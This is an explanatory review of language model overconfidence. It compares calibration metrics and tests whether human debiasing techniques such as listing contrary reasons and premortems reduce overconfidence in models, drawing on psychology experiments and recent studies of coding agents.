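# Which human debiasing techniques transfer to language model uncertainty estimation

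## Overconfidence, and how to tell error detection from blanket hedging

Overconfidence is the tendency to be surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists have measured it since at least the 1970s, usually by asking people general-knowledge questions and having them estimate how likely each answer is to be right. They have also tried many remedies, called debiasing techniques, such as warning people about the bias, asking them to argue against their own answers, paying them for honest probabilities, and training them with feedback.

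Large language models are also often overconfident when a user asks how likely their answers are to be correct. Because these models take instructions in plain language, a researcher can try the psychologists' remedies on them almost word for word, or build the same idea into their training. It is harder to tell whether a remedy has the same effect on a model as on a person, because average confidence can fall in two ways. It may fall mainly on the wrong answers, which is error detection, or by about the same amount on right and wrong answers, which is blanket hedging. Either one reduces overconfidence on a hard test, but only error detection helps a user decide which answers to check.

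### Confidence, calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence in papers on language models, is the probability of being correct that a person or model reports, in words or numbers. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When it is perfect, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the share of answers that are correct. If average confidence is below that share, the person or model is underconfident. These terms describe sets of answers, so one wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't prove overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated judge gets a fifth of such answers wrong.

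*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts what psychologists have called "overconfidence" into three kinds. Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to other people, like a student who guesses that she came top of a class in which half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too certain about what the truth is. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range, such as one with a 90% chance of containing the length of the Nile, and people's 90% ranges contain the true value less than half the time. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of the empirical papers on overconfidence studied overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

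The evidence on debiasing models does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because nearly all of it rests on item confidence, the probability that one answer to one question is right. Item confidence cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy illustrate the problem with a quiz question that asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Somebody who answers "liqueur" with too much confidence overestimates her own performance and is too sure of a fact, and on a single item these are the same error. Separating them requires a question about a set of items, such as how many of ten she got right and how sure she is of that number. A student can then show overprecision without overestimation, for example by being far too certain that she failed an exam she passed. Debiasing researchers are therefore trying to reduce models' item-level excess of confidence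 over accuracy, which mixes overestimation and overprecision.

Overplacement is barely relevant here, although *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) adapted the idea to models. Overprecision can be tested more cleanly. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for ranges around rough numerical estimates. Ranges meant to have a 99% chance of containing the answer contained it 65% of the time.

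### Where a model's confidence figure comes from

Psychologists have to ask people how confident they are, but a model's confidence can also be estimated in other ways. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods, of which ten used token probabilities, 13 used agreement among repeated answers, and four used the model's own statement of its confidence.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. A common prompt requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and the model writes both as text. Models also hedge without being asked, using phrases such as "probably" or "I am not certain", but these hedges are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones contained such a hedge, so about three quarters of the errors had none.

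A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher with access to these numbers can calculate how probable an answer was, for instance as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This score is less objective than it looks, because a probable string of words can be wrong and the score depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held fixed the answers of five small open models, among them Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and changed only the context in which they read the token probabilities. The average token score went from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which was better calibrated, the token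 score or the model's stated confidence. In a hybrid method called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True".

Agreement among repeated answers can be measured without access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the same question several times, perhaps ten, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often the most common answer appears. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared this method with stated confidence and P(True) on 50 hard science questions, using gpt-4.1-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Agreement tracked correctness slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to withhold. However, 50 questions are too few to establish either difference. On competition mathematics,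 all three signals were weak, and stated confidence was almost always near 92% when the model gave a usable figure.

Psychologists' debiasing techniques act on what people report about their own answers. The closest equivalent in a model is its stated confidence, so most of the comparisons between people and models use that.

### How overconfident models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement. The team, which includes Moore of Moore and Healy, preregistered its plan and tested 11 models. Five are marketed by their makers as reasoning models, trained to write out their working before the answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six, which the team called chat models, were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama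 3.1.

Each model answered six sets of questions. Four were conventional sets of true-or-false trivia, multiple-choice science questions, SAT reading comprehension and LSAT logic problems. In the fifth, HaluEval, the model rated a supplied answer that was false about half the time. The team created the sixth, LifeEval. Across all six sets, the models reported 88% confidence in their favoured answer and were right on 79% of questions, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

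Individual results vary widely around that average. On the logic problems, GPT-4o reported 86% confidence and got 36% right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 98% and got 97% right. These two figures are rough because only 86 of the 230 logic problems remained after data cleaning. On the SAT passages, o3 reported 76% confidence and got 98% right. Claude Sonnet 4 reported 96% confidence in the HaluEval answers, of which 52% were true. The prompt presented those answers as the model's own, but that alone does not explain the high confidence, because o3 reported 54% under the same prompt.

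These models date from 2024 and 2025. Results from the second half of 2026 suggest that the degree of overconfidence now depends even more on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 points, while some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by more than 20 points. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated in the same audit.

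The third result is the most extreme. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. The model attempted them in August 2026. An audit removed 13, mostly because they had already been settled or their statements were faulty. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%, and it resolved nine (10.3%).

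Nine new theorems is a remarkable yield, but the model's own probabilities implied about 54 solutions, so its forecast was too high by 51 percentage points. Some of that gap comes from choosing problems for high stated confidence, because such a list will contain many whose confidence was too high by chance. The researchers also have no figures for problems that the model rated below 50%. Even so, the model was overconfident in every confidence band.

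### The hard-easy effect

Open conjectures are among the hardest questions, and hard questions reliably produce overconfidence. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described this pattern in people, along with underconfidence on easy questions. The combination is called the hard-easy effect.

People usually overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, as Moore and Healy's experiment shows. They gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, which were easy, medium or hard. After each quiz, students assigned probabilities to the eleven possible scores, under a payment rule that made honest reporting the best strategy. On average, students believed they had scored 8.64 on easy quizzes, when they had scored 8.86. Their estimate for medium quizzes was 5.93, against an actual 5.92, and for hard quizzes it was 1.50, against an actual 0.71. The error showed no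 steady decline over the session, even though students learned their true score after every quiz. Overplacement follows the opposite pattern, since people tend to think they did better than others after easy tasks and worse after hard ones. This is a good reason to treat the kinds of overconfidence separately.

Testing for the effect in models requires questions of known difficulty, and what seems hard to a person may be easy for a model. LifeEval avoids this problem by using questions whose difficulty can be calculated. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age they have already reached, and the model must guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues computed the real probability from the Social Security life tables. For each age in the range, they multiplied the chance of surviving to that age by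 the chance of dying at it, then added up the products. A question's difficulty is one minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve.

With a radius of one year, the hardest level, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of twenty years, they reported 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Between these two levels, reported confidence rose about 46 points and the true probability rose about 82.

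The team fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against difficulty, and the slopes varied widely. A model whose confidence never changed would have a slope near 1, because each point of lost accuracy would add a point of overconfidence, while a slope of 0 would mean that confidence fell exactly as much as accuracy. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The average was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models.

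Memorisation probably explains some of that difference. The life tables are public, and an automated judge found strong signs of memorised table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But the two Claude Sonnet models showed almost no such signs and still had slopes of only 0.18 and 0.33.

Why does confidence respond too little? The most economical explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy reading of accuracy, and a sensible person discounts a noisy reading. Moore and Healy write the belief of a student who has just finished a quiz as

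expected score = α × m + (1 − α) × y

where m is the score she expected beforehand, y is her gut feeling afterwards, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the noise in the gut feeling. Take m = 5 and α = 0.2. A student who really scored 9 will on average report 8.2, and one who really scored 1 will report 1.8. The first looks underconfident and the second overconfident, though both have done exactly what Bayes's rule recommends. On this view the hard-easy effect is partly a regression artefact, and would turn up in anyone whose confidence is imperfectly tied to accuracy, with or without a bias towards feeling sure.

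Michael and colleagues accept this as the simplest account, and they grant that the 9 points of average overconfidence are partly due to the difficulty of the questions they picked. But they think the account is incomplete, because a person or model can lack a relevant fact without any sign that it is missing, and no amount of careful discounting allows for that. LifeEval offers some support for their view, since the difficulty is visible in the prompt. It takes no subtle self-knowledge to see that a one-year target is much smaller than a twenty-year one.

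LifeEval's claim that the finding is new for AI is too strong. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work by Wen and colleagues in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident on both. LifeEval's contribution is its control over difficulty.

Measured overconfidence depends as much on the test as on the model. Most researchers test debiasing techniques on hard questions, where a technique that lowers every confidence estimate will appear to correct overconfidence.

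### Scores for confidence

The most common calibration score in papers on language models is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers by confidence into bins, usually ten, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

A well-known flaw of ECE is that it drops to zero if every answer is given the model's overall accuracy as its confidence, though the user learns nothing about any particular answer. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates this with such an "absurd" modification, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that on the calibration measures then in use, this method always scores at least as well as truthful forecasting.

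Temperature scaling, a standard form of recalibration, adjusts confidence scores afterwards using a formula fitted to past results, with no new information about the answers. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the fitted formulas mostly lowered confidence across all questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

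The Brier score is harder to fool. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. An answer at 90% confidence costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Giving 50% to everything costs 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. (Some authors add up the squared errors over all the possible answers, which doubles the figure for a two-way question, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

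Accuracy contaminates both scores. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out the case of a model that gives the same confidence q to every answer and is right a share a of the time:

ECE = |a − q|  and  Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If a model's confidence q stays at 0.9 while its accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17. To remove this effect, they compared pairs of open models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighted the answers until the two accuracies matched. In some settings, this reversed more than half of the comparisons between a small and a large model.

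In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103 and the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a score of 0.367. Some of that gap may come from Pro Preview answering more questions correctly rather than from better confidence estimates. The same doubt applies to any debiasing technique that changes a model's answers as well as its confidence.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect separation. The unrequested hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* reached 0.56. Kim and Kang point out that rescaling the scores cannot change AUROC, because it depends only on how confidence ranks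 the answers.

The geometric-analysis experiment shows that a model can be badly overconfident and still be fairly good at telling which problems it solved. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem 50%, but its AUROC was a respectable 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Its average confidence was six times too high. Dividing every figure by six would remove the average overconfidence and leave the AUROC at 0.714, because the problems would stay in the same order. The AUROC is a loose estimate because the model solved only nine problems, but the contrast between the scores is clear.

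The Brier score reacts to calibration and discrimination at once, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Group the answers by confidence level. Then

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration − resolution

Uncertainty is overall accuracy times one minus overall accuracy. It equals the score of someone who gives the overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, so it depends on the test and the share of it that the model gets right. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Lower is better, which is why Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, prefer to call it miscalibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. It is high when accuracy differs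 widely between confidence levels, and zero when accuracy is the same at every level. In 1980, Koriat and colleagues were already applying this decomposition to people's confidence.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, also interprets the calibration term as the improvement in the Brier score from recalibrating, i.e. replacing each confidence figure with the accuracy observed at that figure. Resolution measures how informative the confidence figures are about individual answers. When confidence takes many values, the decomposition requires binning, and its terms may then not add up exactly to the Brier score. The estimates are also biased in small samples.

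### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are correct. All the answers fall into one bin, with a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.30. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

Two techniques now each bring average confidence down to 60%. Blanket hedging assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Error detection assigns 90% to 60 answers, 54 of which are correct, and 15% to the other 40, 6 of which are correct.

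| | Original | Blanket hedging | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given | 90% to all | 60% to all | 90% to 60 answers, 15% to 40 |
| Average on correct answers | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| Average on wrong answers | 90% | 60% | 26% |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Both techniques have a perfect ECE, but their Brier scores and AUROC differ. Murphy's decomposition shows where the difference in Brier score comes from. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every column. The original model adds a calibration term of 0.09 and has zero resolution. Blanket hedging only removes the calibration term. Error detection also removes it, but gains a resolution of 0.135, which lowers the Brier score to 0.105.

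The AUROC is 0.875. Of all the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, 76.5% have the correct answer at 90% and the wrong one at 15%. Another 22% are ties, which count as half and add 11%, for a total of 87.5%.

A user with time to check 40 answers from the hedging model has to choose them at random and will find about 16 of the 40 errors. If she uses the error-detecting model instead, she can check the 40 answers marked with 15% confidence and will find 34 of the errors.

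Suppose both models then take an easy test, on which 95% of the answers are correct. The hedging model still reports 60% confidence, so it is underconfident by 35 points and has a Brier score of 0.17. That is worse than the untreated model, which would have been underconfident by 5 points and scored 0.05.

A model that really detects its errors can also be somewhat underconfident on easy questions. Suppose the error-detecting model still gives 15% confidence to a tenth of its correct answers and to 85% of its wrong ones. Its average confidence is then about 80%, which makes it underconfident by 15 points, but its AUROC remains 0.875.

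### Three checks

Published results are seldom this clean, and most techniques probably do some error detection and some blanket hedging. Three checks help to work out how much of each a technique does, in people as well as in models.

**Comparing how much confidence falls on correct and wrong answers distinguishes error detection from blanket hedging.** In the example, blanket hedging lowers confidence by 30 points on both groups, while error detection lowers it by 7.5 points on correct answers and about 64 on wrong ones. If a paper does not report the groups separately, the next best measure is AUROC before and after the treatment. If the technique also changed some answers, the fair comparison uses only those that stayed the same, for the reason Yang and colleagues give.

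**Debiasing techniques should be compared with simple recalibration.** A larger drop in confidence on wrong answers than on correct ones does not quite prove that a technique detects errors, because recalibration can produce the same pattern. Suppose that most correct answers start at 95% and most wrong ones at 85%. A formula that turns 95% into 90% and 85% into 50% lowers confidence far more on the wrong answers, but it only widens a gap that was already there. The technique should therefore be compared with a formula fitted to some of the model's past answers and tested on others. In the worked example, recalibration alone lowers the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24, so only a score below 0.24 would show that the technique has added information about individual answers. A prompt that only matches the formula has not detected errors, though it can still be useful when there are no marked answers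 to fit a formula to.

Testing a technique on easy questions as well as hard ones helps distinguish error detection from blanket hedging. On a hard test, any general lowering of confidence reduces overconfidence. On an easy test, the same lowering shows up as underconfidence, and the larger the underconfidence, the more of the gain on the hard test was probably hedging. Some models are also underconfident before any debiasing. On the SAT passages, o3's confidence was already 22 points below its accuracy, so a prompt that made it more cautious would have widened the gap.

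## Listing reasons why the answer may be wrong

One of the oldest remedies for overconfidence is to have people list reasons why their answer may be wrong before they state their confidence in it. Psychologists call this considering the opposite. It requires no feedback and no set of questions with known answers.

### The 1980 experiments

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, investigated the source of overconfidence. People may have a sound feeling for how likely they are to be right but translate it into too high a number, which recalibration could fix. Or they may look mainly for evidence in favour of the answer they already prefer, which biases the feeling itself. In that case, making them write down the evidence on both sides should help, even without feedback on how well they are doing.

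In the first experiment, 68 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, they chose an option and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For the next ten, before choosing an option and giving a probability, they filled in a two-by-two grid with every reason they could find for and against each option, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. They spent about three minutes on each of these questions and found about three reasons per question.

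Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Just over a third of that drop came from average confidence, which fell by 2.3 points. The rest came from a 4-point rise in the share of correct answers, which was not statistically significant, unlike the fall in confidence.

The Brier score fell from 0.246 to 0.209. In Murphy's decomposition of the score, the calibration term fell significantly, from 0.022 to 0.005, and Koriat and colleagues called the result "one of the best we have ever observed". Resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but that change was not significant. So the experiment is good evidence that listing reasons improves calibration, but only suggestive evidence that it helps people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

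Recalibration is a harder benchmark to beat, because a perfect formula applied to the volunteers' ordinary answers would have removed the whole calibration term and left a Brier score of 0.224. Listing reasons did better by 0.015, but 0.012 of that came from the uncertainty term, which fell because people got more questions right. The rest came from a gain in resolution, partly offset by the miscalibration that remained.

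The strength ratings give some reason to doubt that the technique detects errors. Within the reasons condition, confidence in an answer correlated with the strength of the first reason for it (0.66), but not with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02) or of the first reason for the rival answer (0.00). The explanation Koriat and colleagues suggest is close to blanket hedging. In their account, having to give contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence than others.

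The second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which kind of reason produces the effect. Everyone answered 30 questions in the ordinary way, then 30 more with an extra task between choosing an answer and stating a probability. One group wrote down the best reason supporting its choice, another the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. Each cell in the table below gives the figure under ordinary instructions, then the figure with reasons, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

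| | Experiment 1: full list | Experiment 2: one supporting reason | Experiment 2: one contradicting reason | Experiment 2: one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 62.9% → 66.9% | 62.4% → 62.2% | 63.8% → 65.3% | 64.5% → 64.6% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% → 69.7%* | 72.2% → 71.6% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 71.2% → 70.3% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.1 → 2.8* | 9.8 → 9.4 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 6.7 → 5.7 |
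| Calibration term | 0.022 → 0.005* | 0.020 → 0.018 | 0.015 → 0.009* | 0.012 → 0.006 |
| Resolution | 0.009 → 0.018 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Calibration improved significantly only in the group that listed reasons against their answers, though that group's fall in overconfidence was not significant. Listing supporting reasons had no effect, presumably because people think of them anyway. Since listing them also took extra work, this result counts against the idea that extra effort alone improves calibration.

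In the table, the calibration term fell by 0.006 and average confidence by 0.9 points both in the group that wrote only contradicting reasons and in the group that wrote one of each kind, though psychologists often cite this experiment as proof that one must ask for contrary reasons alone. Koriat and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier answers rather than with the other groups, so one result was statistically significant and an almost identical one was not. Mixed lists might still work less well, because people who had to give both kinds often wrote a contrary reason that merely qualified the supporting one. A follow-up with 44 more volunteers, who listed a reason for each option before choosing, showed no improvement.

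People also found the task hard. Eleven of the 66 volunteers in the contradicting group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The main analysis excluded them, but the improvement in calibration was still significant when they were included.

### Lawyers, plans and a flu epidemic

The technique's usual name comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which reports two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider opposite possibilities reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Neither experiment was about confidence in an answer to a question, so the paper bears on overconfidence only indirectly. Its more useful lesson is that giving people a specific mental task works better than urging them to be unbiased.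 A prompt writer has the same choice between asking a model for objections and telling it to be careful.

The largest field test found no benefit. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American litigators to pick a case that was heading for trial, name the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving it or better. They followed up 481 of the cases. Before stating a probability, 212 of the lawyers had to give reasons why they might fall short. Their confidence averaged 64.3%, as did that of the 269 who were not asked for reasons. Overall, the lawyers reached their goals in 57% of cases.

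Among the lawyers who were more than 60% confident, those who listed reasons averaged 75.7% and the others 76.6%, and both groups were clearly overconfident. The groups differed only among the least confident lawyers, where those who had listed reasons were well calibrated and the others were underconfident. That comparison involves 27 lawyers in one group and 38 in the other, and no one had predicted the effect.

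The task changed students' confidence but not lawyers', possibly because a lawyer preparing for trial already knows the weak points of the case, so writing them down adds nothing. If so, the technique should help most when contrary evidence is available but the person has not yet looked for it. Lawyers may also have a motive to stay confident, since their job requires them to project confidence. Eighteen of the lawyers asked for reasons declined to give any. Among those who did, only 3.2% gave a first reason that concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side.

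The premortem is a stronger version of the same idea. Members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. In a paper for the 2010 ISCRAM conference, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under one of five conditions. Listing only the drawbacks, listing pros and cons, and the premortem all lowered confidence in the plan more than the baseline did, and the premortem lowered it most. Collins, in *The premortem*, puts its effect at about twice that of either kind of listing, and adds that confidence rebounded most in the premortem group once people had thought of solutions.

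The flu experiment measured how confident people were in the plan but not whether the plan would have worked, so it cannot separate error detection from hedging. Collins points out that the wider evidence is thin. One often-repeated claim is also wrong. In a 2007 article promoting the premortem, Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 experiment he cited found that people produce about 30% more reasons, but it did not measure the quality of those reasons.

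Later work suggests that people who imagine failing tend to look for reasons outside themselves. In the three preregistered studies and a pilot in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy-football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a success. They also made people blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The lawyers' reluctance to mention their own side's preparation fits this pattern. Someone who attributes every possible failure to bad luck may become less confident without learning which of her own judgments was weak.

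### When ten reasons are worse than two

Asking people for more reasons against a belief can strengthen it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker showed this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) for hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was likely all along. Students read an account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won, and some of these had to list either two or ten ways the war could have ended differently. They then estimated how probable the actual outcome would have seemed if they hadn't known it.

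Students who did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. Those who knew that this side had won gave it 58%, the usual hindsight effect. Those who were also asked for two contrary thoughts gave it 54%, which did not differ significantly from either of those figures, and those asked for ten gave it 68%. The pattern was the same in an earlier experiment, in which students judged the chance of the outcome that had not happened.

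How hard the task felt explains the result. Students asked for ten thoughts produced 8.8 on average and gave the task a median difficulty rating of 6 on a seven-point scale, against 3 for those asked for two. They apparently concluded that alternatives so hard to find must be few. The harder students found the task, the more probable they judged the actual outcome (a correlation of 0.78). The experiments concern hindsight rather than confidence in one's own answers, but Sanna and colleagues would expect the same effect wherever people have to search hard for counter-arguments. Koriat's volunteers mostly avoided it because they could stop when they ran out of reasons, and nobody wrote more than four in any cell of the grid.

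This backfire seems unlikely to carry over to language models. A model asked for ten objections will usually write ten, with no obvious equivalent of the difficulty people have in finding the later ones. The opposite problem, that objections come too easily, seems more likely. If a model can write objections to a correct answer as readily as to a wrong one, the number of objections doesn't indicate which answer it should doubt.

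### Coding agents that look for bugs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) contains the closest counterpart in models to the contradicting condition. The researchers tested three models on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The models worked as agents that could read files and run commands over many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

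For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. One version made its estimate before the work began, from the task description and the existing code. Another reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change) and estimated whether it was correct. A third, the adversarial reviewer, saw the same patch but was told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating. All of them could read and search the code, but none could run it. The table gives 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper reports them.

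| Model and estimate | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, before the work | 35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, standard review | 39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, adversarial review | 26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before the work | 77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, standard review | 55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
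| Gemini 3 Pro, adversarial review | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, before the work | 37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, standard review | 34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, adversarial review | 20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The instruction to find bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and lowered ECE in every model. Across the three models, the reviewer gave 45% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, down from 72% without the instruction. The technique's effect on calibration therefore transferred. It was larger than in Koriat's volunteers, but the models were much more overconfident to begin with.

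Kaddour and colleagues also split the fall in confidence by outcome, which few others have done. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed, which is blanket hedging. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which looks like error detection. But neither difference was significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and Gemini's figure for successes is based on only 22 patches.

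Recalibration alone could not produce the whole effect in Gemini and Claude, because AUROC also rose, from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. However, the intervals are wide enough that both gains could be due to chance. AUROC fell slightly for GPT-5.2-Codex.

Kaddour and colleagues directly compared the adversarial reviewer with recalibration for GPT. They used Platt scaling, which passes every estimate through a single fitted S-shaped curve. It reduced the ECE of the standard reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial reviewer. They do not report whether they fitted the curve on the same 100 tasks they used to score it, but such a low ECE suggests some overlap. On 100 fresh tasks, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predicted success rate would typically differ from the actual rate by about 0.04 by chance alone. The 0.01 figure therefore probably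 overstates how well recalibration works. But the margin is so large that a test on new tasks would be unlikely to reverse the result, provided the success rate on those tasks was similar.

A simpler baseline is to give every patch the model's overall success rate, which yields a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Every adversarial reviewer did worse. Whatever extra information Gemini and Claude gained from the bug hunt, their estimates were still too high to use without recalibration.

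Two features of the design make it hard to say what caused the improvement. The adversarial reviewer took an average of 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 a task, against 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the standard reviewer. Koriat's supporting condition showed that extra work alone did not help his volunteers, but Kaddour and colleagues did not test a reviewer that spent as many steps looking for evidence that the patch was right. The reviewers also assessed patches that another agent had written, whereas Koriat's volunteers argued against answers they had just chosen themselves.

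A test on 25 tasks checked whether models are overconfident because they favor their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Confidence was too high in every combination of rater and patch author.

### More information and worse judgment

In all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for standard reviews of the finished patch, even though the reviewer had strictly more information. None of the individual differences is significant. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. For example, one task required a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the correct name of a setting in the underlying Chromium software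 would be hard to find without outside reference. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

According to Kaddour and colleagues, standard reviewers listed a patch's good features and rarely tried to prove it wrong. This resembles the one-sided search that Koriat and colleagues blamed for overconfidence in people.

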